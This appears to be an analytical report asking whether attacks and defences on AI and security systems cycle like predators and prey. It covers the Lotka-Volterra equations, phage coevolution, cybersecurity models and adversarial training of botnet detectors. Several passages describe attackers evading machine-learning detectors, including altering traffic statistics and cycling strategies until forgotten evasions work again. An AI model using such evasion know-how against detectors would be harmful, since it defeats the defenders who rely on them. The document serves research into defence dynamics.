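# Do attacks and defences on AI models cycle like predators and prey, and does adversarial training converge?

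## The predator-prey equations and how to recognise a cycle

An attack on an AI model is an input designed to make the model give a wrong or forbidden answer. A defence is any change to the model, or to the software around it, that makes such inputs fail. Email spam is a familiar example. A spam filter is a program that has learned from labelled examples to tell junk mail from other mail. Suppose it catches a message that offers cheap pills. The sender replaces one letter of "pills" with a digit, and the message gets through. The people who run the filter then collect the altered messages, mark them as junk and train the filter on them, so the sender has to find another way past it. Training a model on attacks found against that same model is called adversarial training.

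The exchange between senders and the filter could go three ways. The filter might become good enough that senders gain little by trying, and both sides settle. Both might keep improving, so that today's filter stops every trick from five years ago and today's tricks would beat every filter from that time. Or they might cycle, with senders giving up on misspelling, the filter slowly losing its ability to catch it, and misspelling then working again. The comparison with foxes and rabbits suggests a cycle, because their numbers rise and fall in turn, a pattern described by the Lotka-Volterra equations. The question is whether those equations, or cycles of any other kind, describe repeated rounds of attack and defence against AI models, and whether adversarial training converges or oscillates. The answer would help anyone who has just made a model harder to attack judge how long the gain will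 last.

### The classical equations

Alfred Lotka applied the equations to predators and prey in 1925, and Vito Volterra arrived at them independently a year later. Volterra wanted to explain a puzzle from the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona, who had noticed that the share of predatory fish in Adriatic catches rose during the First World War, when boats fished less. Write x for the number of prey, y for the number of predators, and a prime for the rate at which a quantity changes over time. Then

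x′ = ax − bxy

y′ = dxy − gy

with a, b, d and g all positive. The term ax stands for prey births: each prey animal adds offspring at the rate a, so prey without predators would multiply exponentially. The term bxy stands for the prey that predators eat. Predators and prey meet in proportion to the product of their numbers, and b sets how many of those meetings end in a death. The same meetings feed the predators and so produce predator births, dxy. The last term, gy, removes predators at a constant rate per head, and predators without prey die out exponentially.

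The equations leave out things that matter as much for the comparison with AI as what they include. They assume that prey never run short of food, predators never get full, and the animals never change, so a fox in the hundredth generation hunts exactly as well as one in the first.

Prey numbers stop changing when by = a, and predator numbers stop changing when dx = g, so the two species can coexist at constant numbers at the point (g/d, a/b). The prey's equilibrium level depends only on constants from the predators' equation, and vice versa. VBD Hub's *Predator–prey dynamics*, a chapter of an online course, adds fishing that removes both species at a rate f, which moves the equilibrium to ((g + f)/d, (a − f)/b). Less fishing therefore leads to fewer prey and more predators, which solves D'Ancona's puzzle.

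With a = 1, b = 0.1, d = 0.02 and g = 0.5, the coexistence point is 25 prey and 10 predators. (Fishing at f = 0.1 would shift it to 30 and 9.) To see what happens close to that point, let u and v be the small distances of x and y from it. Ignoring products of small quantities leaves

u′ = −(bg/d)v and v′ = (ad/b)u.

A surplus of predators pushes prey down, and a surplus of prey pushes predators up. Differentiating the equation for u and substituting the one for v gives u″ = −ag·u, the equation of a pendulum making small swings without friction. The eigenvalues of the system's matrix are ±i√(ag). Their real part determines whether a disturbance shrinks or grows, and it is zero, so the disturbance does neither. The populations circle the equilibrium point with a period of 2π/√(ag), about 8.9 units of time in the example, and the predators trail the prey by a quarter of a period.

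This calculation ignores some terms, and those terms could in principle make the path drift slowly inwards or outwards. A conserved quantity rules that out. Define

V = dx − g ln x + by − a ln y.

The rate of change of V is (d − g/x)x′ + (b − a/y)y′. Substituting the two equations gives (dx − g)(a − by) + (by − a)(dx − g), which is zero, so V stays constant. V is lowest at the coexistence point and rises in every direction away from it, so the points that share one value of V form a closed loop around the coexistence point, and the populations follow that loop.

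The starting populations alone determine which loop the system follows. In the example, starting with 25 prey and 9 predators produces a small cycle, with prey between about 21.5 and 28.8 and predators between 9 and 11.1. Starting with 25 prey and 5 predators produces a much larger cycle, with prey between about 9 and 54 and predators between 5 and 17.6. Neither cycle grows or shrinks over time. If a hard winter killed half the foxes, the system would move to a different loop and stay there. A closed loop whose size is set by the starting point is called a neutral cycle.

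Every loop has the same average populations, whatever its size. Dividing the prey equation by x gives x′/x = a − by, and x′/x is the rate of change of ln x. Over one full cycle ln x returns to its starting value, so the average of a − by is zero and the average of y is a/b. The same step with the predator equation gives g/d as the average of x. Somebody who recorded only long-run averages would see 25 and 10 whichever cycle the animals were on, and might conclude that the system had settled. When two learning algorithms compete in a game, their average play can similarly stay steady while their actual play keeps changing.

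The classical model has an equilibrium for all positive values of a, b, d and g, but it is only neutrally stable. Populations that start anywhere else circle the equilibrium for ever and never settle there. People sometimes say that the model reaches equilibrium for some values of the constants and oscillates for others. That is wrong for the classical model but true of later versions, which add limits on the prey or on how much the predators can eat.

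### Adding limits

According to VBD Hub, small changes to the classical model can make its neutral cycles die away or grow. Real systems always differ a little from the equations, so they are very unlikely to follow an exact neutral cycle.

The simplest change is to limit prey numbers by replacing the births ax with ax(1 − x/K), where K is the number of prey that the habitat can feed when there are no predators. The prey's resting level stays at g/d, and the predators' falls to (a/b)(1 − g/(dK)), provided that K is larger than g/d; otherwise the predators die out for lack of prey. The eigenvalues now have a negative real part, so the endless cycle becomes a spiral into the coexistence point. With K = 100 in the running example, each turn of the spiral is about a quarter as wide as the one before, and the oscillation is soon invisible. With K = 1,000, each turn is still nearly nine tenths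 as wide as the one before, so an observer who watched only three turns in noisy counts could easily mistake the converging system for a cycling one.

Predators also need time to catch and digest each animal. If h is that handling time, a predator's rate of kills is no longer bx but bx/(1 + bhx), which levels off at 1/h however many prey there are. Combined with the ceiling on prey, this gives the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model:

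x′ = ax(1 − x/K) − bxy/(1 + bhx)

y′ = dxy/(1 + bhx) − gy

Its behaviour depends on K, which measures the prey's food supply. The prey's resting level is now g/(d − gbh), and the coexistence point is stable as long as K is below 1/(bh) plus twice that level. With h = 0.2 in the running example, the resting level is 50 prey and the threshold is K = 150. Below K = 50 the predators starve, and between 50 and 150 both populations settle at constant levels. Above 150 they approach a limit cycle, an orbit that nearby paths approach, so they end up in the same oscillation wherever they start.

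| Model (a = 1, b = 0.1, d = 0.02, g = 0.5) | Coexistence point (prey, predators) | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 25, 10 | Neutral cycle; size depends on the start |
| Prey ceiling, K = 100 | 25, 7.5 | Decaying spiral into the point |
| Prey ceiling K = 100, handling time 0.2 | 50, 10 | Settles at the point |
| Prey ceiling K = 200, handling time 0.2 | 50, 15 | Limit cycle around the point |

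Ecologists call the change from settling to cycling the paradox of enrichment, because extra food for the prey destabilises both species and can bring their numbers close to zero at the low point of each cycle. *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation*, a review, reports that extra nutrients destabilise some living predator-prey systems but not others. The destabilised systems are mostly in uniform environments, such as a stirred laboratory vessel, and the others are mostly in patchy environments.

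The two kinds of cycle can be told apart by how they respond to a disturbance. A system on a limit cycle returns to its old amplitude, while a system on a neutral cycle keeps the new one. If attack and defence followed a neutral cycle, one strong defensive effort would permanently change the size of the swings, whereas on a limit cycle its effect would wear off.

### Numbers, strategies and parameters

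Anyone who applies these equations to AI has to decide what x and y count, and "population" can mean at least three things.

The two populations in the equations can be attackers and defenders, or attackers and targets, such as gangs that send spam and the machines open to them. This interpretation is the closest to biology, and some papers on computer security use the equations this way. Attackers who make no money leave, much as starving predators die, and easy targets attract new attackers.

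It can also mean the mix of strategies in use. The number of spammers could stay constant for ten years while the shares who misspell words, hide text in pictures or imitate a bank changed completely. The quantities that rise and fall are then proportions, which must add up to one. In many continuous cultures of bacteria and the viruses that infect them, both populations also reach steady numbers, but *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, a review of such experiments, argues that it is difficult to call this coevolution. A steady count is therefore poor evidence that an arms race is under way or that one has ended.

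Adversarial training may involve only a single model, with no population that breeds and dies. The model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output, and each training step changes them slightly. In a cycle, the parameters, or at least the behaviour they produce, would return close to an earlier state. Two learning algorithms in a game can cycle in this way, but the equations that describe them are not the predator-prey equations.

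*A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) seems to connect AI directly to the Lotka-Volterra equations. It describes a simulated world in which predators learn to hunt by trial and error. Predators lose health at every step unless they eat, and both species reproduce, the prey at a fixed rate. The run that produced cycles began with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares (the millions in the title belong to a separate experiment on hunting in groups). Predator and prey numbers cycled in a pattern that the Lotka-Volterra equations fitted well. The paper gives the lag between them as 90 degrees, but it also describes one curve as peaking at the other's trough, which would be a lag of 180 degrees.

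Yang and colleagues then took predators trained with a prey birth rate of 0.006 and put them into a world where the rate was 0.01. Predators that could keep learning adapted and the cycles continued, but when learning was switched off, the predators died out and the prey multiplied without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that individual intelligence is the key to the ordered pattern. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that predators with habits fitted to one world could not survive in another without further learning. The simulation already included births, starvation and unlimited appetite, which the equations assume.

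Later work weakens the stronger conclusion. In *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026) simulated sheep and wolves that small neural networks steer around an arena. With random settings for feeding, birth and death, no sustained joint oscillation appeared. An optimisation program then adjusted twelve of those settings, using a score that specifically rewarded the features of a Lotka-Volterra cycle, including a delay between the species and the survival of both. Oscillations then appeared whether the networks had evolved to hunt and flee well or had random weights. The animals with random weights, which had grass everywhere so that they would not starve, produced smoother cycles, although their numbers also reached the artificial cap of 400 per species. So the numbers of simulated agents that breed and die at suitable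 rates can follow the equations even if the agents are not intelligent. These results give no reason to expect the same curve in the parameters of one model in training or in the success rate of an attack.

### The lag and the return

If measurements of the two sides of a contest both rise and fall over time, they can be checked against the classical predator-prey equations. The equations predict that predators peak a quarter of a cycle after prey. Plotted against each other, the two series should repeatedly trace a closed loop, always in the same direction.

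Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) provide the best laboratory evidence for both in *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system*. They kept rotifers, which are microscopic freshwater animals, with the green algae they eat under constant conditions. Earlier laboratory systems had tended to lose one species or stop cycling, though a well-known record of weevils and their parasites ran for about 20 cycles. One of the rotifer cultures lasted for more than a year and over 50 cycles, or about 300 predator generations. Across five cultures, the mean period was 6.7 days, and the predator cycle lagged the algae cycle by an average of 93 degrees, just over a quarter of a cycle.

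Even this system kept the lag only 66 per cent of the time. The lag disappeared for stretches of typically about three weeks, during which both species kept oscillating but with no fixed relation to each other, and then it returned on its own. Blasius and colleagues reproduced these breaks in a mathematical model by adding chance events. A short record of such a system could fall entirely within one of the breaks, and anyone who relied on the lag would miss the cycle.

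The cycles also differed from those the classical equations produce. When the experimenters increased the flow of fresh medium through a vessel, the oscillations died out, as a model with a limit cycle predicts. Blasius and colleagues therefore identify the cycles as stable limit cycles. The best record of predator and prey cycling together thus supports later models derived from the Lotka-Volterra equations, and supports the original equations only as a rough approximation.

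In two further runs, they supplied nutrients in pulses every 8 days. Predator and prey numbers came to rise and fall in time with the pulses, and the lag between them stayed essentially the same. Blasius and colleagues treat this pattern of lags as a distinctive sign that one species is feeding on another. It seems a good sign of that, but we can't use it to tell what sets the rhythm. Attacks and defences on AI models also have outside rhythms. If a company released a new model every six months and attackers studied each release, a regular rise and fall in successful attacks might reflect only the release schedule.

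Evolution is a bigger difficulty for the lag. In laboratory experiments, cultures with a single clone of algae as prey had short cycles and the usual quarter-period lag. In cultures with several clones, only the prey could evolve, as predation selected the better defended algae, and the cycles were long, with predators and prey almost exactly out of phase. When both sides evolve, predators can even peak before their prey. Cortez and Weitz (2014) showed this in a mathematical model in *Coevolution can reverse predator-prey cycles*, and pointed to three real systems with that pattern: mink and muskrat, gyrfalcon and rock ptarmigan, and the cholera bacterium and a virus that infects it.

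Ordinary predation can produce the reversal, even though it looks like prey eating predators. Hunting ability has drawbacks for the predator, and defence works against poor hunters. Cortez explains in *Evolution in species may reverse predator-prey population cycles* (2014) that when prey are abundant and predators few, "it may be because there are lots of defended prey", which the predators cannot eat. When predators are abundant and prey few, the remaining prey are easy food. Reversed cycles have turned up only rarely in models or in nature, according to *Reversed predator–prey cycles*, a later modelling study. They still weaken the lag as a test for attack and defence, where both sides constantly change their methods. A quarter-cycle lag is some evidence for a predator-prey cycle in numbers, but its absence rules out very little when both sides can adapt.

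### Testing every version against every other

The rate at which attackers succeed against current defenders is almost useless for detecting a cycle in strategies, because each season's attackers face different opponents. If the rate stays around 30 per cent for years, both sides may have improved enormously at the same pace, repeatedly gone through the same four tricks and four countermeasures, or changed without getting better at anything.

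Researchers can distinguish escalation from cycling by keeping old versions and testing every attacker against every defender, past and future. Suppose a laboratory has stored ten successive attack programs and ten successive versions of the model they attack, and tests all hundred pairs. Under escalation, later attackers and defenders beat all earlier opponents, so attack 8 succeeds against models 1 to 7 and fails against models 9 and 10. Under strategy cycling, old attacks or defences that were beaten become effective again. Attack 8 might succeed against model 7, fail against model 5 and succeed again against model 3. In a grid of the results, escalation produces a solid block of successes on one side of the diagonal and a solid block of failures on the other, while cycling produces stripes.

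Biologists developed this cross-generation test on bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, because both breed fast and survive freezing. A researcher can thaw last month's bacteria and expose them to today's phages. Biologists call escalation "arms race dynamics" and the other pattern "fluctuating selection". In fluctuating selection, parasites adapt to the most common type of host because it is the best target, which gives rare types an advantage. The mix keeps changing, and old types can come back.

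Gandon, Buckling and colleagues compare two such experiments in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*. In 2002 Buckling and Rainey grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a phage, moving samples to fresh medium about every seven bacterial generations. Each move is called a transfer. Phages from two transfers earlier infected a given bacterial population less well than the phages living alongside it, and phages from two transfers later infected it better. This pattern is escalation, and tests over longer gaps were consistent with it. Decaestecker and colleagues studied water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* and the bacteria that infect them, both of which leave dormant stages in pond sediment. They took past versions of both from sediment layers spanning roughly 30 years. The parasites infected water fleas of their own time better than those of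 the past or future, a peak that escalation cannot produce.

The length of the gap matters more than it might seem, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that each side has two types, and that the share of one host type oscillates as ½ + A sin(Bt) while the share of the matching parasite follows as ½ + A′ sin(Bt − C), where C measures how far the parasites trail behind. Take hosts from one moment and parasites from a time D later, and average over the whole cycle. When each sample comes from a single moment, the chance of infection is

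½ + AA′ cos(C − BD).

If the parasites trail by a quarter of a cycle and both amplitudes are 0.3, this comes to 0.50 for parasites from the same time as the hosts, 0.59 for parasites from a quarter-cycle in the future and 0.41 for parasites from a quarter-cycle in the past. Future parasites do better and past ones do worse, as they would under escalation. The curve turns back down only at longer gaps. An AI developer who finds that a new model resists last month's attacks therefore can't tell from this whether attacks from two years ago would work again.

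In this model, the *Daphnia* pattern, with its peak at the hosts' own time, appears only if the parasites trail by less than a quarter of a cycle and the gap D, as a fraction of the period, lies between C/π and 1 − C/π. Gandon and colleagues infer that the parasites in that pond had some evolutionary advantage, such as shorter generations or more genetic variety, that let them follow their hosts closely. So the test can give some idea of which side adapts faster, as well as whether the contest escalates or cycles.

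Escalation and cycling can also be stages of one contest. Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, studied *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its phage over a longer period and found that the arms race slowed down, while fluctuating selection continued throughout and became more important. They explain this by the disadvantages of being a generalist. A bacterium that resists every past phage, or a phage that can infect every past bacterium, is less fit in other ways, and increasingly so as its range widens. Eventually selection favours specialising against the opponents currently present and losing the defence against those that are absent.

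Other phage experiments support this sequence, though not uniformly. In *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum*, *Salmonella* and a phage escalated from transfers 2 to 10 and showed fluctuating selection from transfers 12 to 30. The same paper reports an experiment by Kortright and colleagues with three parallel cultures of another bacterium, in which one culture escalated and two showed signs of fluctuating selection. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes a case outside the laboratory, on horse chestnut leaves, where phages infected bacteria from the recent past best and did less well against bacteria from four months earlier.

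In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found that more nutrients moved bacteria and viruses away from fluctuating selection. In the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model, by contrast, extra food starts a cycle. The results are compatible because the first concerns the mix of types and the second concerns the number of animals, but the claim that "more resources cause cycling" would be true only of the second.

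The closest example of a defence that loses its protection against old attacks comes from a patient with chronic hepatitis C. Gandon and colleagues describe how researchers sampled the patient's blood for years. Antibodies in plasma from 1990 could neutralise neither the 1977 strain of the virus nor the 1990 strain. Plasma from a year later neutralised the 1990 strain, but still not the one from 1977. In principle, a model in training need not lose its old defences, because its developers can keep every attack they have seen and go on training against all of them. Doing so may take more resources than they have or weaken the model in other ways, and Hall and colleagues raise the same trade-off for bacteria.

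Computer programs that evolve against each other have so far behaved more like the later stages of the phage experiments. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, from historical progress, against ancient ones, and global progress, which extends to competitors never met before. Long-term local progress does not guarantee global progress, and none of the earlier experiments they surveyed had found evidence of long-term global progress. Most often, competitors repeatedly abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies, which Simione and Nolfi call a limit cycle. In the terms used here it is strategy cycling, because strategies recur but need not follow a fixed orbit or period.

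## The predator-prey equations applied to computer attacks

Since at least 2004, researchers in computer security have used the predator-prey equations to describe attacks on computers. Most of their papers use one equation for each side, to track a count such as hijacked machines or defensive equipment. Very few of the numbers in those equations come from observed attacks, and the predator is the attacker in some papers and the defender in others.

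### Who eats whom

A worm is a program that copies itself between machines, and most can infect only one kind of machine. Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2004), in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, treated worms as predators and vulnerable machines as prey, and asked how common one kind of machine can become before a single worm cripples the network. They quoted the Lotka-Volterra equations but did not run them. Instead they simulated a network of 12,000 machines, made 1 per cent of them vulnerable, let a worm spread through those, and counted the machines that lost all their connections. They repeated this with 2 per cent, 3 per cent and so on. The damage grew steadily until 43 per cent of the machines were vulnerable, then jumped. When the best-connected machines became vulnerable first, the jump came at about 17 per cent.

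These percentages describe how a network breaks apart. Nothing in the simulation reproduces, recovers or defends itself, so it could not have produced a cycle. Gorman and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as exact figures, and they left applying the equations to real worms for future work.

Mazurczyk, Drobniak and Moore (2015) are more cautious about the analogy in their survey, *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology*. They set out the equations without fitting them to data. They count ransomware as a predator because it "kills" a machine by encrypting its files, but they argue that most malware at the time was closer to a parasite, living off its host for as long as it could stay hidden. They also allow the same program to be predator or prey, depending on its place in the food chain.

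Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Too Expensive to Attack*, modelled denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a server with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers, called bots. They treated the defence as the prey and the bots as the predators. In their equations, defence units multiply on their own when there are no bots, and bots die out when there are no defence units, which taken literally means that a server with no protection would soon be safe.

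Li and colleagues use the equations to argue that defenders should pool their equipment. They reason that with ten times as many defence units, the attacker needs ten times as many bots. The equations do not imply this, because adding defence units only moves the system to a different closed loop with the same average number of bots.

Their estimate that pooling can multiply an attacker's costs by thousands comes instead from giving eight defenders random strengths between 1 and 100 against each of ten kinds of attack. The largest multiple they report, 3,977, matches the sum of all eighty strengths divided by the strength of a defender that happened to draw a 1 against one kind of attack. The sum therefore includes strengths against the nine other kinds. In a separate network simulation, pooling cut legitimate users' average wait under attack from 0.86 seconds with one defender to 0.14 seconds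 with three. But the simulated attacker struck for five minutes in every fifteen whatever the defenders did, so the simulation did not test the predator-prey equations.

Two other groups treated the attack as the prey. Chaikovskyi, Chaikovska and colleagues, in *Modeling the detection process of polymorphic malware based on the Lotka-Volterra model* (2024), studied malware that rewrites its own code to avoid recognition. In their model, malware is the prey and detection methods are the predators, and they set the coefficients by hand. The malware peaks at almost 5 points on their scale with two detection methods and at slightly more than 1 with six. They conclude that using six methods is worthwhile.

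However, the comparison changed several coefficients at once. Only the detection coefficient, b, depends on the number of methods, and the average amount of malware, g/d, does not depend on b. Raising b alone from the value used for two methods to the value used for five leaves the average at 2.33 points and, from the same starting point, raises the peak from about 4.7 points to 5.6. The improvement came from the other coefficients, mainly a much lower rate at which detection methods go out of date.

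In *Lotka-Volterra Dynamics Neural Model for Cyber Risk Assessment* (January 2026), Yevseiev, Kushnerov and colleagues likewise assume that attacks grow unless the defence stops them. The defence grows in response to attacks and decays without them, as its equipment ages and its rules go out of date. These assumptions are more plausible than those of the botnet version, since an unopposed worm spreads and a neglected defence gets worse.

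| Work | Prey | Predator | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorman and colleagues | Vulnerable machines | Worms | Simulated network; equations not run |
| Mazurczyk and colleagues | Depends on the food chain | Depends on the food chain | None |
| Li and colleagues | Defence units | Bots | Random strengths; separate network simulation |
| Chaikovskyi and colleagues | Malware | Detection methods | Coefficients set by hand |
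| Yevseiev and colleagues | Attacks | Defence | Neural network trained on indirect measures |

The choice of roles can be tested. If attacks are the prey, the defence should peak a quarter of a cycle after them, and if the defence is the prey, the order should be reversed. A long record of both quantities could favour one version or rule out both, but none of these papers has such a record.

### Checking the 2026 model by hand

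Yevseiev and colleagues came closest to using data. They took NSL-KDD, a standard collection of labelled network connections, and trained a neural network to label each connection normal or anomalous and to predict the equations' four coefficients for it. The network labelled 80 per cent of connections correctly. They then ran the equations with the predicted coefficients. Normal traffic produced bounded cycles, while a typical anomalous connection produced "escalating oscillations", which they interpret as a growing threat.

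The attack's growth rate and the defence's decay rate set the period of small swings. For normal traffic, the published medians of these rates are 0.0603 and 0.8434, which give a period of about 28 time units. For anomalous traffic, they are 0.0764 and 0.8563, which give about 25. The resting level of attacks is 1.14 for normal traffic and 1.17 for anomalous. So both kinds of traffic should follow closed orbits and behave almost identically.

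The exact equations cannot produce escalating oscillations when all four coefficients are positive, because every path then stays on its closed loop. The network predicted positive values for all four coefficients on each of the 22,544 test connections, so none of them could have produced escalating oscillations.

The growth may have come from the numerical method. A computer solves such equations in small steps, and the simplest method, Euler's, moves in a straight line along the current direction at each step. When the true path is a closed loop, each straight line ends slightly outside it, so the computed path spirals outwards. Near the resting point, each step of length s multiplies the distance from that point by √(1 + αϕs²), where α is the attack's growth rate and ϕ the defence's decay rate. With the anomalous medians, each swing would be about 2.2 times as wide as the one before if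 the steps were one time unit long, and 8 per cent wider if they were a tenth of a unit.

Yevseiev and colleagues do not state which method they used, so this explanation is a guess. It is also incomplete, because Euler's method with equal steps would widen the swings for normal traffic nearly as fast. The two plots may start from different levels or cover different lengths of time.

A more basic problem is that Yevseiev and colleagues calculated the neural network's target values for the coefficients from proxies, such as the share of connections that failed with certain errors, rather than observing an attack grow at the rate α or a defence decay at the rate ϕ. The network's low error therefore means only that it learned to reproduce their formula. Even that error is large for the purpose, because a mean squared error of 0.0027 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05, roughly twice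 the biggest gap between the normal and anomalous medians.

The model builds on an earlier paper with a similar weakness. In *Development of a method for assessing the security of cyber-physical systems*, Yevseiev (2021) defended the approach by saying that its simulations did not contradict the classical Lotka-Volterra graphs. But simulations of the Lotka-Volterra equations should resemble those graphs even if real attacks do not.

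### What has been fitted to real data

None of these papers fits the predator-prey equations to a real time series of attacks and defences, and no clear example has turned up elsewhere. The nearest candidate is *Legitimate firms or hackers* (2019), in which Gary, Marinakis and colleagues ask whether the network of internet-connected devices is winning against hackers, losing to them or in stasis. Fitting the equations could help answer that question, but it would require measuring both sides at the same times, ideally over several cycles.

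Researchers have fitted epidemic models to real malware, which suits the view of malware as a parasite. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) matches infection counts from a Windows malware dataset with a model in which machines are susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered or vaccinated. *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the presence of vaccinations* (2019) treats malware signatures, the patterns antivirus programs use to recognise known malware, as vaccines. It uses observed infections to estimate whether malware spread from machine to machine or from a central source. Such models can describe an outbreak well, but they are much less helpful when an attacker responds to each new signature by writing different malware.

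### Queues of unpatched flaws

Two papers from 2026 count software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break in. New flaws join a queue and leave it when somebody patches them. Defenders can patch only a limited number at once, so a backlog builds up.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or an attacker first exploits it, and a longer queue attracts more attacks. In one example, 5 flaws appear per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. To represent AI on both sides, Yun and colleagues make new flaws, attacks and patching all four times as fast. The distribution of the queue's length stays the same, but exploits rise to 8.24 per unit of time. If only patching stays at its original speed, exploits rise to 13.23.

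Those levels look too low. If 5 flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, at least 2.5 must end in an exploit once the backlog is steady. By the same arithmetic, the case without AI on defence should give at least 17.5. The fourfold rise still holds, because running the same process four times as fast must produce four times as many exploits.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the attackers who gather around each flaw. Every active attacker attracts others, and attackers leave after exploiting the flaw. In the starting example, the number of attackers grows at a net rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20, after allowing for the queue. Both defensive rates exceed the attackers' growth rate, but attackers still exploit a flaw 34 times on average before it is patched.

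Cosandal and colleagues then double the capabilities of both sides. Attackers now grow at 0.55, effective patching rises to 1.20, and discovery rises to 0.50. Since attackers grow faster than defenders discover flaws, the expected number of exploits has no upper limit. Most flaws are still exploited a finite and perhaps small number of times, but the rare ones that stay undiscovered for a long time attract enough attackers to raise the average without limit.

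This result depends on which rates AI is assumed to change. Cosandal and colleagues doubled the rate at which attackers attract others, from 0.4 to 0.8, but did not change the 0.25 rate at which attackers exploit the flaw and leave, so the attackers' net growth rate more than tripled. If every rate in the model doubled, flaws would arrive twice as often, but the average would stay at 34 exploits per flaw. The divergence also requires attackers to keep attracting others for as long as the flaw is open. In the paper's second version of the model, attackers' interest fades, and their number cannot grow without limit.

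Only Yun and colleagues tested their model on real records of vulnerabilities, covering 4,410 of them in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. The model closely reproduced the distribution of the backlog, using separate parameters for different periods. The records contain dates of discovery and patching but no information about attackers, so they support the model's account of patching but don't test its account of attacks.

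The speed-up examples cannot show whether attack and defence cycle, because the defenders' rates stay fixed however many attacks occur. A predator-prey cycle needs each side to respond to the other, but some models with such responses settle into a steady state instead. In the economic model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the contest does so from any starting point, provided that more intense AI attacks do not erode the defence too quickly, though the steady state can still be costly for both sides.

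### Detectors that learn from their attackers

Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, studied attacks on machine-learning models directly. The models were detectors that used traffic statistics to judge whether a connection belonged to a botnet. The data came from Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in Estonia in which one team attacks computer networks and another defends them. An attacking program learned to alter the statistics of malicious traffic. It fooled the detector 15 per cent of the time when it could change them by up to a hundredth of their normal variation, and 97 per cent of the time when it could change them by up to a tenth.

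In a separate test with an older attack method, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues retrained the detector on the altered traffic. After a single round, new attacks by the same method mostly failed. They call this a fixed point, a state in which the contest stops changing. They think it is unlikely to be stable, because the method assumes that attackers want to change their traffic as little as possible, while real attackers can easily disguise it with large changes. The quick convergence is therefore good evidence only about attackers limited to that method.

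They also describe how old attacks could return. A neural network that is no longer trained on one kind of example can lose its ability to recognise it. An attacker could therefore cycle strategies, keeping to one kind of disguise until the detector no longer recognises the others, and then returning to one of those. Storing every past example for retraining could prevent this, but the volume of network traffic may make that impractical.

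The Locked Shields records provide a small part of a cross-generation test. Detectors trained on traffic from 2017 did worse on traffic from 2018, and vice versa. Similarly, the water fleas' parasites did best against hosts of their own time. But a detector should do best on the kind of data it was trained on, and the harmless traffic had also changed between the exercises. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had too little information about the teams' methods to attribute the difference to attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

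Finally, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained an attacker and a detector together. The attacker soon learned to fool the detector reliably, but then its success suddenly collapsed. The detector recovered briefly, then fell to a reward of about 0.4 and stayed there. A reward of 1 would mean that it classified everything correctly. They could not explain why it settled at that level, but suspected that the detector's initialisation made its training unstable. Both learners stopped improving in this run before the detector became good at its task, so the flat training curve did not show that the defence was robust.

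## Two learning algorithms in a zero-sum game

When an attacker and a detector train against each other, as in the last experiment by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, they play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved that every such game with finitely many options has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. His theorem does not show whether two players who improve little by little ever reach it. In the simplest games they circle it for ever, on paths that closely resemble those of the predator-prey equations.

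### Matching pennies

Suppose a spammer has two tricks, A and B, and a filter can guard against only one of them at a time. The filter wins a point from the spammer if it guards against the trick in use, and loses a point to the spammer otherwise. Game theorists call this matching pennies, after a version in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. The game has no pure equilibrium, in which each player sticks to one option, because a player who did so would keep losing to an opponent who noticed. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both players choose at random with equal chances.

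Let x be the probability that the spammer uses trick A, and y the probability that the filter guards against A. Trick A then earns the spammer 1 − 2y on average, and trick B earns 2y − 1. Guarding against A earns the filter 2x − 1, and guarding against B earns 1 − 2x. The replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary biology, make each option's share grow at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. For this game they are

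x′ = 2x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

y′ = 2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The spammer shifts towards trick A whenever the filter guards against it less than half the time. The filter shifts towards guarding against A whenever the spammer uses it more than half the time. So the use of trick A behaves like prey, and the guard against it like a predator.

As in the ecological model, a conserved quantity, here H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y), keeps play on a closed loop. The rate of change of ln H has two terms. The x term is x′(1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)), which equals 2(1 − 2y)(1 − 2x). The y term is y′(1 − 2y)/(y(1 − y)), which equals 2(2x − 1)(1 − 2y). They cancel, so H stays constant. H reaches its maximum of 1/16 only at the equilibrium, and each value between 0 and 1/16 defines one loop.

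If the spammer starts at x = 0.5 and the filter at y = 0.6, both probabilities swing between 0.4 and 0.6. If the filter starts at 0.9 instead, both swing between 0.1 and 0.9. These are neutral cycles, meaning that the starting point sets their size. Small cycles take about 6.3 units of time, and the filter's probability trails the spammer's by a quarter of a cycle.

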